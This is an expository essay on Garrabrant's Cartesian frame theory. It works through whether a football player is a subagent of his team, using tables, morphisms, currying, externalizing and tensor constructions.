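# Is a Member of a Team a Subagent of the Team? Parts, Wholes and Agency

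## The question, and a small football example

In the theory of agency, a subagent is an agent that belongs to a larger agent or acts within it, as a football player acts within a team. The notion is useful because a single event can have more than one agent. When a passer in American football throws the ball to a receiver, who catches it to score a touchdown, a spectator can say of the same event that the passer made the play or that the team did. The passer is not the team, since the team has choices that no single player has. But the passer's throw is part of what the team did, so the two are not separate in the way that opponents are. How, then, is the player related to the team?

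The same question applies to companies, which have more layers. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a corporation that acts as one agent, with sales and finance departments that also act, and employees who act within those departments. A personal assistant in sales might be a subagent of the sales department and of the corporation, but not of the finance department.

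One way to approach the question is to ask where the agent stops and its surroundings begin. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses a sports example in his summary of the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*. If the team is the agent, its environment is the field and the other team, but if one player is the agent, the environment also includes that player's teammates. Shah considers both ways of dividing the game legitimate.

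### Where the theory comes from

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a formal account of such divisions in twelve online posts in October and November 2020, beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. His 2021 paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presents part of the theory to philosophers. Decision theorists usually take a list of acts as given and ask which act is best. Garrabrant and his colleagues study how such a list changes when the description of the world becomes finer, and how the lists of several agents combine when the agents work together.

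A Cartesian frame is exactly a Chu space, a generalisation of the matrix that mathematicians had already studied for its own sake. Pratt's lecture notes *Chu Spaces* (1999) show how to represent ordered sets, topological spaces and vector spaces in this form. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant claims no novelty for the mathematical object, only for its interpretation as a situation in which an agent chooses. His slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020), which share their title with the later paper, list three "conceptual parents" of that interpretation: Marcus Hutter's model of an agent exchanging signals with an environment, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory.

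Game theory already has matrices with choices along both edges, but the usual matrix for a two-player game has no place for a third party made up of the two players together, which the football case needs. Garrabrant complains in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that game theorists divide the world into agents and everything else, and cannot represent agents that overlap. This is truer of games between separate players than of cooperative game theory, where theorists do assign powers to overlapping coalitions. Garrabrant proposes writing a separate matrix for each agent, over one shared set of outcomes, and then studying the relations between the matrices.

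### Options, environments and worlds

There are only a few terms, and an example from Garrabrant's slides illustrates most of them. A walker either takes an umbrella or does not, and it either rains or stays sunny. In the table, U stands for umbrella, N for no umbrella, R for rain and S for sun.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | UR | US |
| **no umbrella** | NR | NS |

Each row is an *option*, something the agent can choose. Each column is a possible state of the *environment*, which is everything outside the agent that helps determine the outcome, including other agents and their choices. Each cell holds a *world*, a possible outcome. A *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds W consists of a set of options A, a set of environment states E, and a rule that assigns a world, written a · e, to each option a and state e. In the table, umbrella · rain = UR. The sets may be infinite.

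An option need not be a single bodily movement. It can be a whole plan, including a plan that depends on what the agent sees. If the walker looks out of the window before deciding, two rows join the matrix:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | UR | US |
| **no umbrella** | NR | NS |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | UR | NS |
| **umbrella only if it is sunny** | NR | US |

The theory makes precise the sense in which the better-informed walker has more power. An agent *ensures* a set of worlds S if it has at least one option a such that a · e lies in S for every environment state e. In the matrix, this means that at least one row has all its entries in S. Both walkers can ensure {UR, US}, the worlds with an umbrella. Only the better-informed walker can ensure {UR, NS}, the worlds in which the walker has an umbrella exactly when it rains, because no row of the first matrix has all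 its entries in that set. An agent that ensures a set also ensures every set that contains it.

The standard is strict. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the walker's birth, and the walker can no longer ensure that she carries an umbrella. She can ensure only that either she carries one or the meteor strikes. This is true however unlikely the meteor is, because the frame contains no probabilities.

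How much an agent can ensure also depends on how finely the modeller describes the worlds. Suppose that a world records only whether the walker stays dry, and suppose that she owns a black umbrella and a red one and that the weather may also be cloudy:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **black umbrella** | dry | dry | dry |
| **red umbrella** | dry | dry | dry |
| **no umbrella** | wet | dry | dry |

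The first two rows are the same, and so are the last two columns. If dry and wet are all that matter, the walker has one umbrella option, and cloud and sun are one state. Deleting the duplicates leaves a matrix with two rows and two columns. Two frames are *equivalent*, or technically biextensionally equivalent, if their matrices match apart from the names of the rows and columns once the duplicates are deleted. Garrabrant notes in *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020) that it makes no difference whether duplicate rows or columns are deleted first. Nearly everything in the theory holds only up to this equivalence, so the number of rows in a matrix means little until the duplicates are gone. A modeller who cared about the colour of the umbrella would use a finer set of worlds, and the black and red rows would then differ.

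The remaining definition connects one frame with another. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway in uncertain weather. The worlds are numbers for how much she likes each outcome. She then discovers a country road, which adds the bottom row:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
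| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Call the frame with the top two rows C and the frame with all three D. A *morphism* from C to D is a pair of maps. One map, g, runs forward and turns each option of C into an option of D. The other, h, runs backward and turns each environment state of D into an environment state of C. The two must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a of C and every environment state f of D, where the dot is the rule of C and the star is the rule of D. The equation compares two routes to a world. Begin with an option from C and a state from D. One can translate the state into C's terms and look up the result in C, or translate the option into D's terms and look up the result in D. The answers have to agree in every case. For the driver, g sends seaside to seaside and highway to highway, and h leaves the weather as it is. Seaside in the sun gives 7 by either route,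 and the other five combinations also agree.

There is no morphism from D back to C. The country road always yields 6, and 6 never occurs in C, so the forward map cannot send that option to any option in C.

Garrabrant reads a morphism from C to D as an interface through which the agent of C can take the place of the agent of D, and as a sign that the agent of D is at least as strong as the agent of C. He acknowledges in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* that this talk of strength needs care. An agent can be stronger because it has more rows, like the driver with a third road, or because it faces fewer columns, like a student who has learned that her teacher is a harsh marker and no longer has to allow for a typical one. An agent can have one kind of strength without the other, and some pairs of frames have morphisms in both directions without being equivalent.

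### The passing play

The football example has three players. A passer throws the ball left or right. A receiver on the same team runs left or right. A defender from the other team covers left or right. If the throw and the run go to different sides, the pass is incomplete (I). If they go to the same side and the defender is on the other, the result is a touchdown (T). If all three go to the same side, the defender breaks up the pass (B). The worlds are I, T and B.

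Taken as one agent, the team chooses a throw and a run together, and only the defender remains outside:

| team | defender covers left | defender covers right |
|---|---|---|
| **throw left, run left** | B | T |
| **throw left, run right** | I | I |
| **throw right, run left** | I | I |
| **throw right, run right** | T | B |

Taken alone, the passer chooses only the throw. The receiver's run moves into the environment, next to the defender's choice, and the columns multiply:

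| passer | run left, cover left | run left, cover right | run right, cover left | run right, cover right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **throw left** | B | T | I | I |
| **throw right** | I | I | T | B |

Each table has eight cells, one for each combination of left and right that the three people can choose. The tables contain the same facts about the play and differ only in whether the receiver's run is part of the agent's choice or part of its circumstances. The receiver's table is the passer's with throw and run exchanged. The defender's table is the team's with rows and columns swapped, so cover left and cover right are the rows and the team's four joint choices are the columns.

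The middle rows of the team's table are duplicates, so up to equivalence the team has three options: both left, both right, and a mismatch. The passer's table has no duplicates, but this depends on the choice of worlds. If the scorer recorded only whether the team had scored, I and B would merge into "no score", and the passer's first and last columns would be identical, because the team fails to score in both, whichever way he throws.

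No row in either table consists only of T, so neither the team nor the passer can ensure a touchdown. This is because the tables describe a play in which nobody can react to anybody else. If the passer and the receiver could both see where the defender was going before they chose, the team would gain a row for "both go to the open side", with T in every column.

They also leave out preferences and probabilities, so nothing in them ranks a touchdown above an incomplete pass or makes the defender more likely to cover left. Garrabrant means the theory to describe what agents could do, and leaves utilities and predictions of behaviour for others to add later. Garrabrant and colleagues list probability over environments as future work. The omission matters particularly for a team. "Throw left, run left" appears as one option open to one chooser, though nobody on the field makes both choices, and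 the table doesn't show how two players come to act on the same row.

### Three questions about one relation

The question about the player and the team runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The tables bear most directly on power. They let us compare what the passer can bring about, given everything the receiver and the defender might do, with what the team can bring about. Apart from choosing the worlds, this requires little more than comparing rows and columns.

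A further question is whether the player is literally a part of the team, as a wheel is a part of a car. Garrabrant's formal relation cannot settle this by itself, because he applies the word "subagent" more widely than "part". *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020) gives two standard cases, the football player and a person who has committed to carrying an umbrella. Garrabrant treats the committed person as a subagent of the same person before the commitment, but few people would call her a component of her earlier self. Philosophers who study social groups have instead approached parthood by asking what kind of thing a team is.

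We can also ask whether the player and the team are both agents in any sense beyond having a table. As an illustration, Shah builds a frame for the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets melt or stay frozen. He says outright that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, but the frame is still well formed. So a table for the team is not evidence that the team has aims or judgements of its own. The passer's table is not evidence about the passer either, since it would stay the same if a machine that throws left or right took his place.

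## What it means for a player to be a subagent of the team

To compare the player's power with the team's, we need a relation between their two tables. A morphism from one agent's frame to another's is not enough by itself, because it shows only that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. For example, compare the walker who has to allow for a meteor with a walker who has the same umbrella options and no meteor to allow for. There is a morphism from the threatened walker's frame to the safe walker's, whose forward map leaves the options unchanged and whose backward map sends rain to rain and sun to sun. But it would be odd to call the threatened walker a part of the safe one, since a meteor strike appears nowhere in the safe walker's table.

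Garrabrant's definition of a subagent excludes this case by also requiring that every situation the smaller agent can face correspond to some situation of the larger agent. Garrabrant and colleagues give three versions of the definition and prove them equivalent. The covering definition is the easiest to check, the currying definition shows most clearly how the relation connects to teams, and the categorical definition is the shortest.

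### The covering definition

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two frames over the same worlds. The agent of C is a subagent of the agent of D, in symbols C ◁ D, if for every state e in E there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a state f in F such that

h(f) = e.

In other words, the backward maps of the morphisms must together reach every column of the smaller agent's table. The threatened walker fails this test because no backward map can reach the meteor column. If one did, the equation for morphisms would require a meteor strike among the safe walker's worlds, which include none.

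In the passing play, C is the passer's frame and D is the team's. The passer faces four environment states and the team faces two. The receiver's run supplies the morphisms, one for each direction:

| | receiver runs left | receiver runs right |
|---|---|---|
| **g(throw left)** | throw left, run left | throw left, run right |
| **g(throw right)** | throw right, run left | throw right, run right |
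| **h(cover left)** | run left, cover left | run right, cover left |
| **h(cover right)** | run left, cover right | run right, cover right |

Each column of this table is one morphism. The forward map pairs the passer's throw with the receiver's run to give a joint choice by the team. The backward map pairs the defender's cover with the same run to give a state of the passer's environment.

These are morphisms only if the two routes to a world agree. Suppose the receiver runs left, the passer throws left and the defender covers right. In the passer's table, "throw left" against "run left, cover right" gives T. In the team's table, "throw left, run left" against "cover right" also gives T. The other seven combinations also agree, because both tables describe the same play.

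The run-left morphism reaches the two states in which the receiver runs left, and the run-right morphism reaches the other two. Together they cover the passer's environment, so the passer is a subagent of the team. The receiver is also a subagent of the team, by the same argument with throw and run exchanged.

The check needs both morphisms. A single backward map starts from the team's two environment states, so it can reach at most two of the passer's four. Garrabrant and colleagues say their covering definition is equivalent to requiring one morphism whose backward map reaches every state. This is a mistake, since that requirement would exclude the single player in a team whom they use to explain the idea. Their proofs use only the weaker condition, which allows different morphisms for different states. The driver who gives up the country road meets the stricter condition, because she faces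 the same weather before and after. The stricter condition is close to the standard definition of a subobject in category theory, which uses a single morphism, so a player is not a subobject of the team in that sense.

### Why the team is not a subagent of the passer

The team is not a subagent of the passer. The team has the option "throw left, run right", which yields I whatever the defender does. A morphism from the team's frame to the passer's would have to send this option to one of the passer's two throws, and that throw would have to yield I in all four of his states. Neither throw does, because each leads to B or T when the receiver runs in the same direction as the throw. So there is no morphism from the team to the passer, and the team's environment cannot be covered.

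This is an instance of a general result that Garrabrant proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), that if there is a morphism from C to D, then the agent of D can ensure every set of worlds that the agent of C can ensure. His proof uses a frame with a single row and one column for each world in some set S, so its agent has only one option and the world is certain to lie in S. A morphism from this frame to C picks out a row of C whose entries all lie in S, so such a morphism exists exactly when the agent of C can ensure S. If there is also a morphism from C to D, composing the two gives a morphism from the single-row frame to D, so the agent of D can ensure S too.

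The team ensures {I} and the passer does not, so there is no morphism from the team to the passer. A subagent with at least one environment state does have a morphism to its superagent, so by the same result it cannot ensure anything that the superagent cannot.

### The currying definition and the inner game

The covering check does not explain why the relation should have anything to do with teams. The currying definition does this by treating the team's options as the outcomes of a smaller game. In the passing play, the passer is the agent of this inner game, the receiver is its environment, and the outcome is what the team does:

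| inner game | run left | run right |
|---|---|---|
| **throw left** | throw left, run left | throw left, run right |
| **throw right** | throw right, run left | throw right, run right |

The inner game is itself a Cartesian frame, but its cells hold the rows of the team's table instead of worlds. Call it Z, and write a ⋄ x for the joint choice that results when the passer picks a and the receiver picks x. To get from a joint choice to a world, we still need the defender. The rule for the whole play is

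a • (x, f) = (a ⋄ x) ⋆ f,

where f is the defender's cover. We look up the team's choice in the inner game, and then look up the world in the team's table. If the passer throws left and the receiver runs left, the inner game gives "throw left, run left". If the defender covers right, the team's table gives T for that choice.

Garrabrant and colleagues write D°(Z) for the frame that this procedure produces. Its options are those of Z, and its environment states are all pairs of a state of Z and a state of D. By the currying definition, C ◁ D if C is equivalent to D°(Z) for some frame Z over the options of D's agent. For the passing play, the eight cells of D°(Z) are exactly the passer's table, so we don't have to delete duplicates.

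This also shows what the passer's environment consists of. It is the product

{run left, run right} × {cover left, cover right},

that is, the rest of the team combined with the team's own environment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the step from Z to D°(Z) as zooming out, from the player among his teammates to the player facing both his teammates and everything outside the team. With more players only the sizes change. If each of the eleven players on both sides chose between two moves, the passer's inner game would have 2 rows and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 columns. His full table would have 2²¹ = 2,097,152 columns, one for each combination of moves by the other 21 players.

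The name comes from currying, a technique in logic and computer science that turns a function of several arguments into a function that takes some of them and returns a function of the rest. The passing play takes a throw, a run and a cover, and yields a world. If we supply only the throw and the run, we get a rule that assigns a world to each cover. For example, "throw left, run left" gives B if the defender covers left and T if he covers right. Each row of the team's table is a rule of this kind, and these rules are the outcomes of the inner game.

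An example from the Alignment Newsletter shows that a member can have much more influence over the group's choice than the passer has. Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and the only two worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". As a team they simply choose between the two, and their environment has a single state. Alice's inner game looks like this:

| inner game | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
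|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | team presses | team presses |
| **Alice does not press** | team presses | team does not press |

Nothing outside the team affects the button, so replacing "team presses" with "pressed" in this table gives Alice's full table. Alice can settle the team's choice by pressing, whereas neither of the passer's throws settles what his team does. But she cannot ensure that the team doesn't press, because Bob may press. The team has an option that always leaves the button unpressed and Alice does not, so she is a subagent of the team but the team is not a subagent of her.

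### The categorical definition

The remaining version is defined with only frames and morphisms, not particular options or environment states. It uses a special frame, written ⊥, whose agent picks the world. This frame has one row for each world and a single column. For the passing play, the rows are I, T and B.

A morphism from the passer's frame to ⊥ amounts to fixing everything around the passer. Suppose the receiver runs left and the defender covers right. Throwing left then gives world T, and throwing right gives world I. The forward map of the morphism sends each throw to the corresponding world, and the backward map sends the single state of ⊥ to "run left, cover right". There are exactly four such morphisms, one for each of the passer's environment states.

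By the categorical definition, C ◁ D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥. In the case just described, the run-left morphism first turns "throw left" into "throw left, run left" and "throw right" into "throw right, run left". The team's morphism for "cover right" then turns these joint choices into T and I. The morphisms for the other three states factor in the same way, so whenever the passer's throw decides the world, it does so through a choice of the team.

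Garrabrant and colleagues use this version as their main definition and put the covering definition in an appendix, as a tool for proofs. The categorical version is compact, but its connection to teams is not obvious. Shah, who explains most of the theory without equations in the Alignment Newsletter, left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive.

### Why the three definitions agree

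The covering and categorical definitions are almost the same statement. Morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one to one with the states in E, and those from D to ⊥ with the states in F. If we follow a morphism (g, h) from C to D with the morphism for f, the combined backward map ends at h(f), so the result is the morphism for e exactly when h(f) = e, which is the covering condition.

To get from covering to currying, we have to construct an inner game Z from the morphisms alone. Garrabrant and colleagues make each morphism from C to D an environment state of Z, and let the option a, played against the morphism (g, h), produce the joint choice g(a). In D°(Z), the column for the morphism (g, h) and the state f then has the entries g(a) ⋆ f. By the equation for morphisms, these equal a · h(f), so the column is a copy of column h(f) of C. By the covering condition, every column of C has at least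 one such copy. Since both frames also have the same options as rows, they are equivalent.

The passing play shows why the last step needs equivalence rather than identity. The passer's frame has eight morphisms to the team's, and only two correspond to something the receiver does. One of the others sends "throw left" to "throw right, run right" and reverses the defender's cover, so the worlds still match. The construction therefore gives an inner game with eight columns and a full table with sixteen. After we delete the duplicate columns, the passer's four remain.

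In the other direction, suppose C is D°(Z) for some inner game Z. Fix one state x of the inner environment, such as "run left". Sending each option a to a ⋄ x and each state f to the pair (x, f) gives a morphism from C to D. As x varies, these morphisms reach every pair (x, f), so together they cover the environment. The run-left and run-right morphisms arose this way. With a little more work, the argument extends to frames that are only equivalent to D°(Z).

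These proofs are all short, but short proofs in this theory have been wrong before. Ramana Kumar, a reader of Garrabrant's post on controllables and observables, found a counterexample to its claim about what a combination of two agents can control. Garrabrant, who had considered the proof trivial, removed the claim.

### The defender and the spectator

By the currying definition there only has to be some inner game that reproduces the smaller agent's table. Nobody has to be playing it. This has an awkward consequence for the defender, who belongs to the other team. Consider the following inner game, in which his cover determines what the passer and the receiver do:

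| inner game | in step | out of step |
|---|---|---|
| **cover left** | throw left, run left | throw left, run right |
| **cover right** | throw right, run right | throw left, run right |

Combining this with the two columns of the team's table gives four columns for the defender. The "in step" column gives B over T in one case and T over B in the other, and the "out of step" column gives I over I twice. The defender's actual table has the same four columns, one for "both left", one for "both right", and two for the mismatches. So the defender meets the definition of a subagent of the team, even though he is trying to stop it.

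This happens because the worlds are too coarse. I, T and B record only which of the three players went to the same side, so the table's entries do not show who made which choice. Suppose instead that each world records the throw, the run and the cover, which gives eight worlds. A morphism (g, h) from the defender's frame to the team's would then have to satisfy a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f. On the left the defender covers a, and on the right he covers f. The two sides can be the same world only if a and f are the same, but the equation has to hold for every a and f. So there is no such morphism, and the defender is no longer a subagent of the team. The passer still is, because for each of his two morphisms both sides of the equation describe the same throw, run and cover.

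Even with finer worlds, a spectator can count as a subagent of the team. Suppose he can cheer or stay silent. If the worlds differ only in what the three players do, his two rows are identical and he in effect has one option. For any joint choice of the team, we can build a morphism that sends his one option to that choice, and these morphisms cover every world that can occur in the play, so he is a subagent. The definition holds for every member of a team whose options are the joint choices of its members, but also for some non-members. Given a choice of worlds, we can use it to confirm that a player's power fits inside the team's, but whether he belongs to the team depends on facts that are not in the table.

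### Goals, beliefs, probability and time

Some of the missing facts concern the players' minds. If a gambler bribes the receiver to lose the game, the receiver still has the same options with the same results, and he remains a subagent of the team. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that others will use the theory to study such cases. They ask whether the members' values match those of the group, how much a group suffers when some members have different values, and which members matter most.

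Beliefs make no difference either. A passer who is certain that the receiver will run left has the same table as one who has no idea, or who doesn't even know he has a teammate. Similarly, a receiver who runs left 99 times in 100 contributes the same two columns as one who tosses a coin. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that, with probabilities and values added, one could apply a single standard, such as maximising expected utility, to both an individual and a group.

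Time is missing in a weaker sense. As Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter, frames have no built-in order of events, but a modeller can still represent a sequence by using plans as options, as with the walker at the window, and whole histories as worlds. Suppose that the passer sees the receiver's run before he throws. He then has four plans:

| passer who watches | run left, cover left | run left, cover right | run right, cover left | run right, cover right |
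|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always throw left** | B | T | I | I |
| **always throw right** | I | I | T | B |
| **throw to the receiver** | B | T | T | B |
| **throw away from the receiver** | I | I | I | I |

He is still a subagent of the team because, once we fix the receiver's run, each plan amounts to a particular throw and so still corresponds to a joint choice. The team gains nothing new, since it already chose the throw and the run together.

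The watching passer can now make sure that the pass is incomplete, so the earlier argument that the team is not his subagent no longer works. But there is still no morphism from the team to him. The team has two options that never yield I, "both left" and "both right", while the passer has only one such plan, which is to throw to whichever side the receiver chooses. A morphism would have to send both of the team's options to that plan, which is impossible because they lead to different worlds whichever side the defender covers.

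## How the rest of the team shapes one player's options

### Moving the receiver across the boundary

Whether or not the passer watches the receiver, he makes only part of the team's choice. Cartesian frame theory has a special relation for this case, narrower than the general subagent relation. It starts from a single rule for the whole play. Write p(x, y, z) for the world that results from throw x, run y and cover z, so that p(left, left, right) = T. All of the following frames use this rule, and they differ only in which choices belong to the agent:

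| frame | the agent chooses | the environment settles |
|---|---|---|
| **team** | throw and run | cover |
| **passer** | throw | run and cover |
| **receiver** | run | throw and cover |

To get from the team to the passer, we move the run from the middle column to the last one. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *externalizing* the run, and they build a definition on it. The agent of C is a *multiplicative subagent* of the agent of D, written C ◁× D, if there are sets X, Y and Z and a rule p from triples (x, y, z) to worlds such that

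D ≃ (X × Y, Z) and C ≃ (X, Y × Z),

where ≃ means equivalence and p supplies the worlds in both frames. The name refers to the product X × Y, which pairs every choice by the player with every choice by the rest of the team. Several players can also cross the boundary together. If we externalize everyone except the passer and his blockers, the remaining frame describes those players as a unit.

The passer has two rows and the team has four options, none of which is open to him, because each includes a run. In Garrabrant's terms, an *additive subagent*, such as the driver who gives up the country road, has only some of its superagent's options. The passer is a *multiplicative subagent*, which means his options are less refined than the team's. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this also separates the theory from social choice theory, where the members and the group have preferences over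 the same alternatives. Here the group can choose things that no member can.

We can also test for the relation using inner games. A subagent is multiplicative if some inner game reproduces its table and contains every option of the superagent. The passer's inner game contains all four joint choices, so he is multiplicative. The driver without the country road is not, because her remaining roads never yield the value 6. But the spectator is multiplicative too, because we can give him an inner game with one row that lists all the team's joint choices. So the multiplicative relation is no better than the general one at picking out who belongs to the team.

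### A throw as a block of joint choices

A modeller may know the team's options without knowing how they divide into choices by its members. For this case Garrabrant and colleagues start from a partition of the options, that is, a division into blocks that do not overlap and leave nothing out. If we group the team's joint choices by throw, we get two blocks:

- **Throw left:** {throw left, run left; throw left, run right}
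- **Throw right:** {throw right, run left; throw right, run right}

When the passer throws left, he narrows the team's behaviour to the first block, and the receiver picks one of the two joint choices in it. The construction therefore represents the passer's options as blocks. It represents each of the receiver's options as a function q that selects one member from every block. If A is the set of the team's options and B is the partition, A/B denotes the set of all such functions. The passer's frame has B as its options and A/B × E as its environment states, with the rule

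b ⋄ (q, e) = q(b) · e.

We look up which joint choice q selects from the passer's block b, and then look up the world in the team's table. In the passing play there are four functions:

| receiver's function | selected from "throw left" | selected from "throw right" |
|---|---|---|
| **run left** | throw left, run left | throw right, run left |
| **run right** | throw left, run right | throw right, run right |
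| **run to the ball** | throw left, run left | throw right, run right |
| **run away from the ball** | throw left, run right | throw right, run left |

The original play had only the top two. A receiver can follow either of the others only if he sees the throw before he runs. The bottom two appear because the partition records which joint choices share a throw, but not which share a run, as "throw left, run left" and "throw right, run left" do. The construction therefore allows every way of selecting one member per block. The passer's table now has eight columns, or seven without duplicates, compared with four in the original.

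Both versions of the passer are multiplicative subagents of the same team. The rule p describes teammates who choose without seeing each other, while the partition construction describes teammates who take turns. We can also reverse the order of the turns by grouping the joint choices by run and letting the passer select from each block. He then has the four plans of the passer who watches the receiver.

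*Internalizing* moves a choice the other way, from the environment to the agent. Suppose we start with the passer's original table, group its four environment states by run, and give the agent the choice of run. The agent again has the team's four joint choices, but the defender now selects a cover for each run:

| team | cover left | cover right | cover the receiver | leave the receiver open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
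| **throw left, run left** | B | T | B | T |
| **throw left, run right** | I | I | I | I |
| **throw right, run left** | I | I | I | I |
| **throw right, run right** | T | B | B | T |

The last two columns were not in the team's original table, and they require a defender who can see where the receiver runs. Internalizing, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the inverse of externalizing, reverses the direction of the move but does not always restore the original frame.

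### What the passer and the team can ensure

We can now compare the power of the passer with that of the team. It is enough to list the smallest sets that each can ensure, since the larger ones follow:

| agent | smallest sets it can ensure |
|---|---|
| **team** | {I} and {T, B} |
| **passer** | {I, T, B} |
| **passer, when the receiver always runs left** | {I} and {T, B} |
| **passer who sees the run first** | {I} and {T, B} |

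The team can ensure {I} by sending the throw and the run different ways. It can ensure {T, B}, a play in which the ball at least reaches the receiver's side, by sending them the same way. The passer alone can ensure only {I, T, B}, because each of his throws can lead to I, T or B. Of the seven non-empty sets of worlds, the team can ensure five and the passer one.

This changes if the receiver always runs left, which removes half of the passer's columns:

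| passer | defender covers left | defender covers right |
|---|---|---|
| **throw left** | B | T |
| **throw right** | I | I |

The passer now ensures {T, B} by throwing left and {I} by throwing right. Garrabrant and colleagues call deleting columns *assuming*. It can never reduce what an agent ensures, because if all of a row's entries lie in S, the ones left after the deletion do too. So the passer has less power when the receiver is free to run either way than when the receiver has a fixed job.

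With a fixed receiver, the passer can ensure the same sets as the team, but the two are not equally powerful. If the defender is certain to cover left, the team can score by having the passer throw right and the receiver run right. The passer can only choose between B and I, because his receiver is running to the side the defender covers. The list of ensured sets doesn't show this difference, because it allows for the defender covering either side.

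The table also fits the general rule that a subagent with at least one environment state cannot ensure anything that its superagent cannot. Suppose the passer has a throw x that ensures S. The team can then ensure S by choosing x together with any run y, because every world that can result is in the passer's row for x and therefore in S.

A morphism (g, h) from the subagent to the superagent maps an option a that ensures S to an option g(a) that also ensures S, since g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every environment state f of the superagent.

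The condition on the environment guarantees that such a morphism exists, and the rule fails without that condition. Suppose the receiver's position is vacant, which we represent by an empty set of runs. Then there are no joint choices, so the team has no options and ensures nothing. The passer's table has two rows and no columns. An empty row has no entries that could fall outside a set, so he "ensures" every set, even the empty one. He is still a subagent of the team, because he has no environment states to cover.

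### Building a team from its members

So far we have started from the team and taken players out of it. In another 2020 post, *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant instead combines two agents into a team. He imagines a supervisor who takes control of both a mining robot and a drilling robot. The result is the *tensor* of the two robots' frames, written C ⊗ D.

If C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the options of the tensor are all pairs (a, b). The environment is harder to define, because part of what surrounds each agent is the other agent. Once the second agent has chosen, a state of the team's environment has to provide a complete environment for the first, and vice versa. Garrabrant therefore defines such a state as a pair of maps, g from A to F and h from B to E, that satisfy

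a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a)

for all a and b. The two sides give the world as the first agent's table has it and as the second agent's table has it. The pair (g, h) is a morphism from C to the frame D with its rows and columns swapped.

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* works this out for three friends, Jack, Kate and Luke, who vote on whether to have a party. Each world is a list of the people who voted in favour. Jack and Kate each have two options and four environment states. There are 16 possible maps in each direction, which makes 256 pairs, but only two pairs satisfy the equation. They correspond to Luke voting for the party and voting against it. This is the right answer, since Luke is the only one outside the team of Jack and Kate.

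The tensor works less well with coarser worlds. Suppose a majority decides and the worlds record only whether the party happens. If Jack and Kate both vote in favour, there will be a party whatever Luke does. But their tensor includes a state in which there is no party however they vote, so in the tensor they cannot ensure one. It includes this state because each of them could separately face a situation in which their own vote cannot bring about the party. The equation holds when we match these two situations, even though they cannot occur together when Jack and Kate both vote in favour.

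Under a different voting procedure, the extra state would be correct. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the majority rules or one of the three becomes dictator. If Luke is dictator, he can cancel the party even if the other two vote for it. After we delete duplicates, Jack's and Kate's tables are the same under both procedures, so we cannot work out from their tables alone what the two can do together.

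The passing play has the same problem. If each world records the throw, the run and the cover, the tensor of the passer and the receiver is the team's frame, with two environment states, one for each cover. If the only worlds are I, T and B, the tensor has eight states. In four of them, as in the real play, the pass is incomplete exactly when the throw and the run go to different sides, and in the other four, exactly when they go to the *same* side. Every joint choice leads to I in some states, T in others and B in the rest, so the combined agent can ensure only {I, T, B}, no more than the passer can ensure alone.

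Garrabrant's remedy is to delete the spurious states. He illustrates it with the unilateralist's curse, a situation in which any one member of a group can impose an outcome on everybody. Each of two players has a button that destroys the Earth. The tensor of their frames has two columns:

| pair of players | nobody else has a button | the Earth is destroyed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | destroyed | destroyed |
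| **only the first presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **only the second presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **neither presses** | survives | destroyed |

With only these two players, the second column is a mistake, because including it would mean that the pair cannot ensure that the Earth survives. The column would be correct if there were a third player with a button.

A *sub-tensor* keeps some or all of the tensor's columns. We can delete columns as long as we can still recover each member's frame, up to equivalence, by externalizing the other member. In the two-button example, the tensor has two columns. We must keep the first, because without it there is no world in which the Earth survives, and each player's own table contains such a world. We can keep or delete the second, so there are two sub-tensors, the full table and the table with only the first column. Garrabrant proves that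 an agent is a multiplicative subagent of a team exactly when the team is equivalent to some sub-tensor of that agent's frame with another frame.

The condition allows many different models of the team. For the passing play with worlds I, T and B, 193 of the 256 ways to keep some of the eight columns satisfy it, and one of these describes the actual team. Another keeps two states, one in which every matching throw and run gives T and one in which every matching throw and run gives B. This would describe a defender who either reads the play correctly or is fooled by it. The passer's and the receiver's tables stay the same, but the team no longer gains anything from choosing between left and right. The modeller therefore has to know how the players are connected, or use worlds fine enough to record those connections.

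We can also describe a team with one member missing. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* defines a frame C ⊸ D, which represents D with a hole in the shape of C. Its options are the morphisms from C to D, and its environment states are pairs of an option of C and a state of D. Let C be the passer and D the team. If the worlds record all three choices, there are two morphisms, one for each run, and each environment state is a throw paired with a cover. This frame is the receiver's table, so the team without its passer is the receiver. With the worlds I, T and B, there are four distinct options, but two are spurious because they pair a run with a reversal of the defender's cover.

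### When only one player can carry the ball

In all these constructions the members choose independently, and every combination of their choices is possible. This is not true of every team. Suppose that exactly one of two running backs, the left back or the right back, has to carry the ball, and that a defender guards one of them. He stops the carrier if he guards the right man, and otherwise the carrier gains ground. The worlds record who carries the ball and what happens to him:

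| team | defender guards left back | defender guards right back |
|---|---|---|
| **left back carries** | left back stopped | left back gains |
| **right back carries** | right back gains | right back stopped |

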